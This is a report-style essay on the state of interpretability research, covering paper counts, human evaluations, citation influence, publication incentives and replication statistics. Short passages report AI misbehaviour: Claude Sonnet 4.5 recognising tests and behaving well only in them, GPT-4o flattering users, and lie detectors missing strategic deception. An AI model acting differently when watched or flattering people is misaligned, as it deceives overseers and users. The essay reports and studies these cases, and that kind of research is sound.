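| Tests the faithfulness of explanations | 56% | 62% | 55% |
| Is mainly about mathematical theory | 20% | 4% | 2% |
| Proposes a new evaluation metric | 17% | 12% | 20% |
| Formally defines interpretability or explainability | 11% | 0% | 4% |
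| Includes a user study | 11% | 19% | 20% |

The categories overlap. Since 77% and 74% add up to 151%, at least 51% of the papers both propose a method and compare it with others. The 17% with a new metric may not all be evaluation papers, because a paper can introduce both a method and a metric. The 23% whose main contribution isn't a new method may not all be evaluations either. Gemini had to choose between a new method and an analysis of existing ones, so a purely theoretical paper would also count as a "no". None of the 20 questions measures the share of papers that mainly evaluate methods.

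A "new method" is often a new kind of model. Gemini classified about half of the papers as mainly studying models designed to be interpretable, and only a quarter as mainly explaining a black-box model after training. Most methods in the first group can't explain an existing model such as GPT-2 small, because using them would mean replacing it.

To check Gemini's accuracy, Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves answered 25 randomly chosen questions about papers and agreed with it on 22, or 88%. With so few checks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 96%. The checks were spread over 20 different questions, so they provide very little evidence about the accuracy of any one answer in the table.

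The majority of new methods would survive a fairly high error rate. Suppose Gemini recognised every method paper but also mistook 30% of the other papers for method papers. If the true share were t, it would report

t + 0.30 × (1 − t),

which equals 77% when t is about 67%. Rare claims are more vulnerable. If Gemini wrongly found a user study in 12% of the papers that had none, it would report more than 11% even if nobody had run a single one. That is unlikely, because a user study is easier to recognise than, say, a formal definition, but 25 checks can't rule it out. The share of new methods was similar at all six conferences, between 75% and 80%. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on one unusual year, but it isn't a check on accuracy, since Gemini could have made the same mistakes every time.

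The figures for CVPR and ACL are based on very few papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues write that they analysed 79 papers from CVPR and 108 from ACL, but the percentages in the table match whole numbers of papers only if the totals were about 26 and 56. The 19% for user studies at CVPR would then represent five papers.

### Three estimates of how often researchers test on people

The lowest estimate comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With the help of a librarian, they searched Scopus, a large database of publications and preprints, for titles and abstracts with a phrase such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning". They found 18,254 papers. A second search narrowed these to 253 that also had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Three people scored each of the 253, set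 16 aside as off topic, and found that 128 had tested the method with people. The result depends heavily on the denominator:

128 / 18,254 = 0.7%, but 128 / 237 = 54%.

The 0.7% figure assumes that none of the 18,001 unread papers included a human study. But the second search looked for words such as "experiment", "trial" and "interview" after "human" or "user", and left out "study". It would have missed an abstract that described a user study with 40 doctors unless the abstract also used one of the other phrases. So 0.7% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate. The denominator may also be too large, because the first search would include papers with no new explanation method to validate, such as a hospital study that applied a standard attribution tool.

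For *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues read the papers in a much smaller set. They searched the titles of papers at 12 computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". After exclusions, they had 361 papers that introduced, applied or evaluated an explanation method. Of the 312 that introduced one, 22% included a user study and 58% a quantitative evaluation. Another 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked sensible.

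| Count | Papers in the denominator | Who read them | Share with a human study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from a database, over about a decade | People, but only 253 | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three conferences, 2023 to 2025 | A language model | 11% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method at 12 conferences, 2014 to 2020 | People | 22% |

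Suh and colleagues argue that even if their search was off by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would include human tests. The other two counts suggest that the error is at least considerable. Moshkovitz and colleagues report a share of 10.6% before rounding, or about 65 of 617 papers, and the other count's 22% of 312 papers is about 69. The two sets come from different years, so together they contain roughly 134 papers with user studies, more than Suh and colleagues found in a decade of the whole literature.

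The 22% and the 11% are not evidence of a decline, because they come from different samples. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method, and their 12 conferences included CVPR and ACL, where Gemini's figures were 19% and 20%. In their sample, about 20% of papers each year from 2016 to 2020 included a user study, with no clear trend. The share with only anecdotal evidence fell over the same period, and the share with a quantitative evaluation rose slightly.

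A paper can evaluate its explanations quantitatively without testing whether they are faithful. Nauta and colleagues sorted the evaluations by twelve properties of a good explanation, and most of the papers with a quantitative evaluation measured only one or two. The most common were coherence (agreement with what people already believe) and how well the explanation reproduces the model's output. Correctness, their term for faithfulness, was less common. An attribution method that highlights the bird in a photograph scores well on coherence even if the model's classification depended on the branch.

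Human studies vary just as much. Only 23% of the user studies that Nauta and colleagues found involved experts in the field where the method would be used. That is about 5% of all the papers that introduced a method. Among the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked people whether they found the output explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors. Few of these studies would qualify as tests of uplift.

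### How people choose and check methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. They excluded nine of the 43 respondents because they had used only models that are interpretable by design, and analysed the other 34. About 71% of those worked in universities, so the results mostly describe researchers rather than companies that use these tools in products.

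When respondents were asked why they had picked a particular method, 53% said it was easy to implement or well documented, 47% said it was popular, and 29% mentioned rigorous research and testing. They could give several reasons, so some who chose a method because it was popular may also have thought it was well tested.

They checked the explanations in these ways, again with several answers allowed:

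- 44% compared them with expert knowledge.
- 38% ran sanity checks suited to the problem.
- 35% used a quantitative metric.
- 12% ran a user study.
- 24% didn't check, including 15% who assumed that the explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge can favor explanations that look right over faithful ones, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned. If a model predicts pneumonia from a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images, a faithful explanation will look wrong to a doctor, and one that points to the lungs will look right. The doctor's surprise may be the most useful result of the comparison, but someone using agreement as the test would discard the explanation that caused it.

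When asked about difficulties, 15 of the 34 respondents (44.1%) said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, 15 had trouble explaining the results to end users, and eight didn't know which method to choose. If the respondents were a random sample, the 95% interval for the 44.1% would run from about 29% to 61%. They weren't, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even so, 76% said the methods had helped moderately or significantly. Both answers can be honest, but people who can't check an explanation are poorly placed to know whether it helped.

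Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that practitioners ignore metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for their work. The survey doesn't establish this, because it didn't ask people why they hadn't used metrics. They may not have known about them or had time to use them. A fairer conclusion is that a large minority wanted a way to check explanations and didn't have one they trusted.

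The survey also suggests a gap between what researchers write about and what people use. Feature attribution was the main topic of only 18% of the conference papers, but 71% of respondents (24 of 34) had used it. Concept-based explanations, which include sparse autoencoders, were the main topic of 31% of papers, and 29% of respondents had used them. For mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal mechanisms, the figures were 19% and 12%. Counting papers by main topic is different from counting the tools people use in projects, and established tools naturally have more users. Even so, for many users the most useful comparison would be between attribution methods.

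### Who cites interpretability research, and for what

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, studied what happens to this research after publication. They collected all 2018–2023 papers from ACL and EMNLP, the two main conferences on language processing, and every paper that these cite or that cites them, for a total of 185,384 papers. They used a classifier to guess the topic of each paper outside the original ACL and EMNLP set. On two extra sets of papers with known topics, it recognised interpretability and analysis papers with 78% and 88% accuracy.

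Their category includes any work that aims for a deeper understanding of language models, even if it only tests what a model gets wrong without examining its internals. The number of such papers at the two conferences rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023. They are cited relatively often, and most of the citations seem to come from papers on other topics. A random paper in the category from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from that year.

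Semantic Scholar, which supplied the citation data, labels citations as background, use of a method or comparison of results. The most influential interpretability and analysis papers were cited mainly as background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results. Highly cited papers on other topics were cited mainly for their methods, as expected, since many introduced popular models or datasets.

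*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* takes this as evidence that interpretability's influence is mostly conceptual and that most citations don't credit it with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. The data only partly support this, since the labels don't record whether anyone changed a model. Mosbach and colleagues also looked at 456 papers on other topics that drew heavily on one of the ten most cited interpretability and analysis papers. More than a third of the 456 proposed new methods, including ways of reducing bias that built on datasets for measuring stereotypes. But 28 of the 50 most cited papers on other topics didn't draw heavily on any interpretability and analysis work.

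New methods were less dominant among the 50 most cited interpretability and analysis papers than in the conference count. They appeared in 26% of the papers, while evaluation was a main contribution in 32%. The evaluation category includes evaluations of language models, such as the stereotype datasets, as well as evaluations of interpretability methods. The percentages don't separate the two, so they don't show that evaluating interpretability methods is a good way to get cited.

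Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in the field, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability or analysis. Most thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower but still possible without this research. Those who worked on it rated its effect on progress lower than the others did, perhaps because they know its weaknesses better, or because they were judging the average paper while outsiders see only the famous ones. The research was rated very important for work on bias by 72% of respondents, but 31% thought it was not important for engineering large language models.

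When asked what was missing, 25% of those who answered mentioned a unified understanding or a bigger picture. Practical uses, improvements to models and findings that people can act on came next. In 10% of the answers, people complained that researchers don't agree on which methods are reliable, which makes results hard to evaluate. These were free-text answers, so people who didn't mention a problem might still have agreed with it if asked.

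A small piece of evidence about usefulness comes from a workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML in 2025. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, at least one reviewer flagged 21.8% of the submissions as not actionable enough. This doesn't mean that reviewers agreed on a fifth of the papers. If each paper had three reviewers who judged independently, and each flagged 8% of papers, then

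1 − (1 − 0.08)³ ≈ 22%

of papers would get at least one flag. The figure also says little about interpretability in general, because people who submit to a workshop on actionable research are presumably trying to be actionable.

### Replications, benchmarks and negative results

Nobody seems to have published a count of replications, benchmarks or negative results in interpretability since 2025. Chanin cites several negative results on sparse autoencoders alone, and *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) is a reproducibility study of interpretability methods on medical data. But these examples don't show what share of the literature such papers make up.

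An older review by Nauta and colleagues comes closest to counting the papers that mainly evaluate explanation methods. Of the 361 papers it included, 49 (14%) applied or evaluated methods without introducing one. The number of these papers rose substantially in 2019 and again in 2020. The 14% combines applications and evaluations, so at most 14% of the papers mainly evaluated methods.

Counts of conference papers miss results published elsewhere. Google DeepMind, for example, published its negative results on sparse autoencoders as a forum post. Lan and colleagues describe replications, criticisms and small counterexamples as scattered over blog posts, social media threads, chat servers and private messages, where they are easily lost. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they missed work on forums and company blogs. Some of that work would also be hard to replicate. *Feature Superposition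 in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several of the measurements it relies on come from companies' own reports about models that outsiders can't access.

What counts as a replication can also be unclear. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a network. A third paper repeated the earlier work, found that both explanations were partly right, and reconciled them under a new framework. A classifier that had to label this third paper as a new method or an analysis could reasonably have picked either.

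Studies that examine papers more closely tend to be very small. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) audits ten papers by hand, including the one on the store sentence, for how openly they state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Ten papers are enough to show that a problem exists in well-known work, but not how common it is.

Counts also depend on the search terms. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability" and found only 9 publications from 2023 and 23 from 2024. Gemini found several times as many at three conferences over roughly the same period, about 117 (19%) of the 617 papers.

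The field is also changing quickly. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as the year before. In the count by Moshkovitz and colleagues, the topic's share rose from 8% at ICML 2023 to 30% at ICLR 2025. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) had found that the mix of approaches in language research was fairly stable over a decade, apart from a rise in explanations written in ordinary language. A count that ends in early 2025 may already describe current research poorly, and most of the benchmarks and controls for sparse autoencoders appeared in 2025 or later.

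Researchers in other fields have counted their replications. In *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy*, Reimer, Mayer and Volkamer (2026) found 24 repeated user studies published at 13 venues between 2016 and 2025. None was an exact replication, and it was often hard to tell from a paper what had changed from the original study. The researchers also read the venues' calls for papers and surveyed the replicators about their motives.

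## How publication incentives affect the choice of research

By one count, 77% of the interpretability papers at three leading conferences mainly propose a new method. Many researchers probably just enjoy inventing methods, but critics of the field think that academic publishing also pushes them to do it. Their explanation has four steps:

1. Reviewers prefer a new method to a test of existing ones.
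2. A careful comparison takes more work than a new method with a few demonstrations. It can also offend the people whose methods do badly, and some of them may review it.
3. No agreed benchmark forces a new method to prove that it improves on the others.
4. Authors therefore choose their own tests, and can report the ones on which their method does well.

Nobody seems to have tested this explanation as a whole in interpretability. Some steps have evidence from other sciences, and others rest mostly on anecdotes.

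### The evidence for each step

The clearest evidence that journals favour novelty comes from outside machine learning. *Scientific Utopia* (Nosek, Spies and Motyl, 2012) cites a 1990 survey in which 94% of journal editors said their policies did not list replications among the research they encouraged. A large majority preferred to publish new findings, and some called replications a "waste of space".

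In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, wrote that there were "not enough incentives" to work on data and benchmarks, and gave the lack of papers as evidence (quoted in Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025, *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*). For interpretability itself, the only evidence is testimony. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad and colleagues write that a new method can be enough to get a paper accepted, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering", but they give no figures. Acceptance rates for new methods and for comparisons would help to test this claim, but nobody seems to have published them.

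Reviewers don't always reward novelty. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) cites an experiment that randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found that highly novel proposals got lower scores. It also cites a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which human reviewers were more likely to select those that people rated as more novel. Perhaps reviewers prefer moderate novelty, such as a new SAE design, which is different enough to publish but still familiar enough for them to judge.

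The evidence that comparisons and critiques are poorly received is mainly anecdotal, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. In their experience, reviewers are often indifferent to the criticised work and occasionally have a connection to it. One researcher found that a new optimiser, an algorithm for training networks, had beaten only a badly tuned competitor. He reported this on Twitter but never wrote it up, because he thought the field wouldn't value the paper. Another critique, of a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), has 2% as many citations as the original. However, this is only one pair of papers, and people cite the original for many reasons besides believing it.

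Researchers who check their own work can also lose a paper. In a study with 1,979 participants, Motyl and Nosek found that political moderates judged shades of grey more accurately than extremists did (p = 0.01). Before submitting the result, they repeated the experiment with 1,300 people, and the effect vanished (p = 0.59). They didn't publish, and Motyl lost a promising paper just as he was preparing to look for an academic job. They admit that they couldn't ignore the second experiment because their colleagues knew about it. An interpretability researcher who reruns an experiment with new random seeds spends much less, but could lose a paper in the same way.

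The complaint that interpretability lacks an agreed benchmark was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Orgad and colleagues say mainstream machine learning has a "forcing function", the requirement that a new method show gains on established benchmarks. Interpretability has had MIB, AxBench and SAEBench since 2025, but authors don't have to use them.

Authors have plenty of room to choose which scores to report, particularly since the scores are noisy and often disagree. Measuring several outcomes and reporting only those that "worked" is one of the ordinary practices that Nosek and colleagues say produce false results. Researchers can do this without being dishonest, because once they have seen the results, they may sincerely find the favourable test more reasonable than the others.

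There is less evidence about how often interpretability researchers hide bad results. In 2023 Stephen Casper looked up the four papers at NeurIPS 2021 with "interpretability" in their titles. He judged that none tested its method on anything of practical value, and one called its attributions "obviously better" than the alternatives. This suggests that authors set their own tests, but not that they hid bad results. To find that out, someone would have to compare the scores that researchers planned to use with the ones they reported.

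### How often a published win is real

Selective reporting can mislead even if every test is sound. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, and a researcher compares them on seven independent scores. Each score has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" improvement by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30.

If a researcher tries seven independent scores, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, and reports only the best, the chance of an apparent success is 30%. Real scores are usually correlated, which lowers this chance, and it would be 5% if all seven always agreed. Using a stricter threshold of about 0.7% for each score (5% divided by seven) lowers the overall chance to just under 5%. Readers can make this correction only if the paper reports how many scores the researcher tried.

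A second calculation shows what replication adds. Suppose researchers test 1,000 new methods on one score each, and 10% of the methods are better. Each experiment has a 50% chance of detecting a real improvement (its power) and a 5% chance of a false positive when the method is no better.

| | Really better | No better | Share of wins that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods tested | 100 | 900 | – |
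| Win the first test | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| Win an independent replication too | 25 | 2.25 | 92% |

Without replication, a published win is only slightly more likely than not to be a real improvement. With one successful replication, it is fairly trustworthy. A failed replication is less informative, because half of the real improvements also fail the second test. Of the 67.75 methods that win once and then fail, 25 (37%) are really better. Replications with more power are more informative. If the replications here had the 99.5% power of Motyl and Nosek's, fewer than 1% of the methods that failed would be really better.

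The two problems combine if every researcher reports the best of seven independent scores. False wins then rise from 45 to about 272, while nearly all of the 100 good methods win on at least one score, so only 27% of published wins are real. Requiring each win to replicate on the reported score raises this share to 79%.

The inputs to this calculation are invented, and nobody knows what share of new interpretability methods help. If 30% did, 81% of wins on a single score would be real even before any replication. The calculation also assumes that false wins come from luck. If the replication uses the same badly tuned baseline as the original experiment, both will favour the new method. Weak baselines accounted for some of the advantage that SAE probes once seemed to have, and repeating those comparisons exactly would not have revealed the problem.

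### How to divide the effort

Critics of the current mix of research disagree about what should replace it. Casper wanted researchers to judge tools by whether they help with engineering tasks, such as finding a planted fault, and to build benchmarks around such tasks. But in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, he said the field needs both basic science and applied work. He emphasised applications partly because he thought most interpretability research in AI safety aimed at basic understanding, and partly because applications give clearer signs of whether the field is making progress.

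Orgad and colleagues want reviewers to reward work according to how precisely it specifies an action someone could take and how well it tests whether that action helps. Saying only that a finding "could inform safety research" would rate low on both. They also want authors to compare interpretability methods with prompting and finetuning, not just with each other, which they call "grading on a curve". They don't ask this of all research, and they accept that exploratory work can lead to useful applications later.

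Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers should first settle what an explanation is for, which properties it needs and how to test them. In their survey, 34 people who used explanation methods named 40 different ones, and 24 mentions of feature attribution covered 16 techniques, which suggests that the field is scattered. Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to count problem formulation and evaluation design as contributions in their own right. They mainly criticize methods that are supposed to help users, and largely exempt research that studies a model's internals for scientific understanding, which would include much of the work on circuits.

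*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, written in 2025 by Neel Nanda and others on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends starting from a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for a more distant goal. Extracting a hidden aim that researchers have trained into a model is one such task. The paper advises researchers to try the simplest methods first and design a new one only when those fail. It also allows them to explore out of curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, after which they must come up with a task that can test their findings.

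The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering direction for test recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better, despite all the research that had gone into them.

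### The case for leaving the field alone

One argument against more standards is that current methods are too poor to standardise. If many of them are broken, refining and comparing them could waste time better spent looking for new ones. Another is that deep learning developed through trial and error, with theory following later. Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss both objections and reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions became more accurate, while interpretability has no such signal. This reply is fairly strong, since even a researcher who wants to drop a bad method needs some test, such as AxBench, to show that it is bad.

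Benchmarks can narrow a field, because researchers optimise for what is measured and may neglect questions that are hard to score. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test made of such cases but miss strategic deception. The leading method on MIB in 2026 is a milder example. It trains directly on one of the benchmark's two measures and does poorly on the other.

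Exploratory research may also prove useful in ways nobody can predict. Orgad and colleagues cite the interpretability researcher David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research on these grounds. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) is reluctant to dismiss any area because neural networks, language generation and reinforcement learning were all unfashionable before they became central to AI. But his examples all succeeded, and a fair comparison would include the unfashionable ideas that never led to anything, of which there are presumably many more.

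Potts also gives two examples to answer people who say that interpretability has produced no improvements. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a better image classifier. More recently, the discovery of induction heads (attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern) led to better versions of another type of language model. Some people consider analysis overrated in an engineering field, and Potts replies that structural engineers need models of wind.

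Potts concedes more on safety. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, interpretability played no part. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term, while investing seriously in interpretability for the long term.

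He wants the field to stay "creative" and "chaotic", but he also asks for deeper theory, studies of phenomena that people care about, and more concrete improvements to models. He favours methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement, though he admits this could narrow the field. Google DeepMind's team doesn't think ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models should stop. Most of the disagreement is about what the next researcher to enter the field should do, and none of these writers gives a figure for how effort should be split.

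### Incentives at company laboratories

Researchers at AI companies depend less on conference reviewers, at least in principle. Google DeepMind's team says it chooses problems based on how much they matter for making advanced AI go well and what its members are unusually good at. It is also willing to do work that isn't really interpretability. A company that has to finish an audit before releasing a model has a good reason to use whatever method works, including a steering direction computed from two prompts.

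Yet the same team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured its progress by how well they reconstructed activations for a given number of active entries. The SAEs improved on this measure, but the team didn't know what a lower reconstruction error meant for anything it wanted to do. It now thinks it would have progressed much faster with proxy tasks. Conference reviewers can't be the whole explanation, because a convenient measure can also mislead researchers who don't need to impress them. However, company researchers also publish and may care about their standing with other researchers.

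Companies have an incentive to present their safety tools as effective, which works against comparison, and they can decide which results to release. Outsiders often can't check these results, because most interpretability methods need a model's weights, and companies usually keep those of their best models private. Google DeepMind did, however, publish its negative results on SAEs. This account relies on companies' own statements or general reasoning, and nobody seems to have studied how such incentives affect which interpretability results appear.

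### What the remedies have changed

NeurIPS's track for datasets and benchmarks gave people who build tests a place to publish. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS renamed it the Evaluations & Datasets Track and widened its scope (NeurIPS, 2026). The track now explicitly welcomes negative results, audits and reproductions of earlier evaluations, and a submission "need not 'beat a baseline'". According to its call for papers, accepted papers go through equally strict review and appear in the same proceedings as main-track papers. These changes address the preference for new methods, but the 2026 conference is only now taking place, so it is too early to judge their effect. Even for the original track, showing that it changed what people work on would require comparing the number of benchmark papers before and after it began in 2021.

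Shared tasks limit researchers' freedom to choose which scores to report. Entrants in the BlackboxNLP shared task couldn't pick a favourable test afterwards, but they could still choose which models and tasks to enter. Requiring every entry to cover all of them would remove that choice, but it would also exclude teams that can't afford to run the larger models.

Another approach is for a journal to accept sound work without requiring a new method. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) invites reproducibility studies and gives accepted ones a certificate. Schaeffer and colleagues report that even at TMLR, one author had to argue forcefully against indifferent reviewers to get such a study accepted.

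Journal papers also attract less attention than conference papers, which NeurIPS has tried to change. Its 2026 Journal Track features 88 journal papers, 64 of them from TMLR. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* also makes the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, an official track for the first time. The track accepts both successful and failed replications, but TMLR must already have accepted the study, and the claims it tests must come from papers published since 2025. This excludes replications of older results, such as the 2022 circuit for the store sentence.

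Nosek and colleagues warned in 2012 that a separate journal for negative results would confirm their low status. The reproducibility track partly avoids this by putting its papers on the programme of NeurIPS, a prestigious conference. But the papers don't appear in the conference proceedings, which may matter to researchers applying for jobs.

Schaeffer and colleagues propose a broader track for refutations and critiques. It would accept papers that reproduce an earlier result exactly but show that the original authors misinterpreted it. Reviewers would judge a critique partly by the influence of the work it criticises. The original authors would take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. The most obvious danger is hostility between research groups. Refutations can also be wrong, and Schaeffer and colleagues mention one whose authors had to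 revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments.

NeurIPS published this proposal in its 2025 position paper track. The changes for 2026 cover part of it, but neither call for papers mentions linking a critique to its target. Judging critiques by the influence of their targets makes sense for correcting famous errors, but in interpretability it would leave most of the many little-known methods unchecked.

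### Cheap papers and the arXiv cap

All of these remedies depend on people having time to check papers, and AI has made papers much easier to write. arXiv, the archive where researchers in this field usually post work before peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month while it improves its moderation.

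The cap has not stopped the growth. arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The number might have risen further without the cap, so one month isn't enough to measure its effect. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that co-authors can easily get around the cap by taking turns to submit, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper.

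The cap also does not favour comparisons over new methods. Someone posting three short replications in a month faces the same limit as someone posting three new methods. Avasthi (2026), who objects to the policy, notes that rejected submissions count towards the total. She argues that arXiv is limiting how much science enters the record based on how much time its volunteer moderators have.

An earlier rule probably affected the mix of papers more. Since late 2025, arXiv has required review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review before it will post them. Ordinary research papers are exempt (The Decoder), so a paper on a new method can go online at once. The rule was a response to the large number of AI-generated reviews, but it also delays surveys that compare methods, in a field that arguably has too few of them. Under a third rule, authors who submit unchecked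 AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension (CERN Courier, 2026).

Liu, Wang and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how cheap papers and hurried reviewing could reinforce each other. Let x be the share of authors who write mainly to get accepted, while the rest do riskier exploratory work. Let y be the share of reviews that rely on superficial signs of quality. The advantage of each shortcut is

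α + βy for authors, and γ + κx for reviewers.

In the case that worries them, β and κ are positive, so each group benefits more from its shortcut as the other's becomes more common. For example, if α is −0.2 and β is 0.5, authors benefit from writing for acceptance once y exceeds 0.4. If AI then makes such papers easier to write and raises α to −0.1, the threshold falls to 0.2. More authors write for acceptance, reviewers have more to read, and more of them start to skim. The community can get stuck with authors who write to please reviewers and reviewers who barely check, because nobody gains by changing first. A temporary programme that pays for careful reviews could have a lasting effect if it moved enough people back across the threshold.

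The model uses illustrative inputs and serves as a warning rather than a forecast, but Liu, Wang and colleagues collect some evidence that superficial checks miss real faults. In one audit of AI research systems, checkers who saw only the finished manuscript detected methodological problems with 53.7% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when they could also see records of how the system did the work. In another study, AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers that reported invented experiments. Interpretability papers may be especially prone to this problem because a few plausible examples can make a wrong explanation convincing.

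### Replications by AI

AI can also make replications cheaper, and NeurIPS's reproducibility track includes automated methods for replicating papers. Much interpretability research should suit automated replication, because the experiments often use small models with public weights and rerunning an evaluation can cost a few dozen dollars. Studies with human participants would still be slow and expensive, and researchers without access to private models still couldn't replicate experiments on them.

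Whether this improves the literature depends on which grows faster. Suppose that when methods become easier to produce, only 1% of new ones really help, instead of the 10% assumed earlier. With the same power and false-positive rate, only 9% of first wins are real. One successful replication raises this to 50%, and a second raises it to 91%. The field would then need two replications to reach roughly the confidence that one gave before. But AI may instead propose better methods than people do, which would raise the share that help.

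AI agents can also try far more variants than a person would. In the Pando study, Claude Code tried 78 ways to improve the investigator. If 78 useless and independent variants each had a 5% chance of appearing to work, there would be a 98% chance that at least one did. Zhong and colleagues reported the number of attempts, so readers can take it into account. If a paper described only the best variant, readers would take it for an ordinary new method. An agent could quickly retest such a result on new data, and would usually find that the gain had disappeared.

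Easier replication doesn't remove the other obstacles. Researchers still have to decide which comparison is fair, tell colleagues that their method failed, and persuade reviewers that the result is worth publishing.
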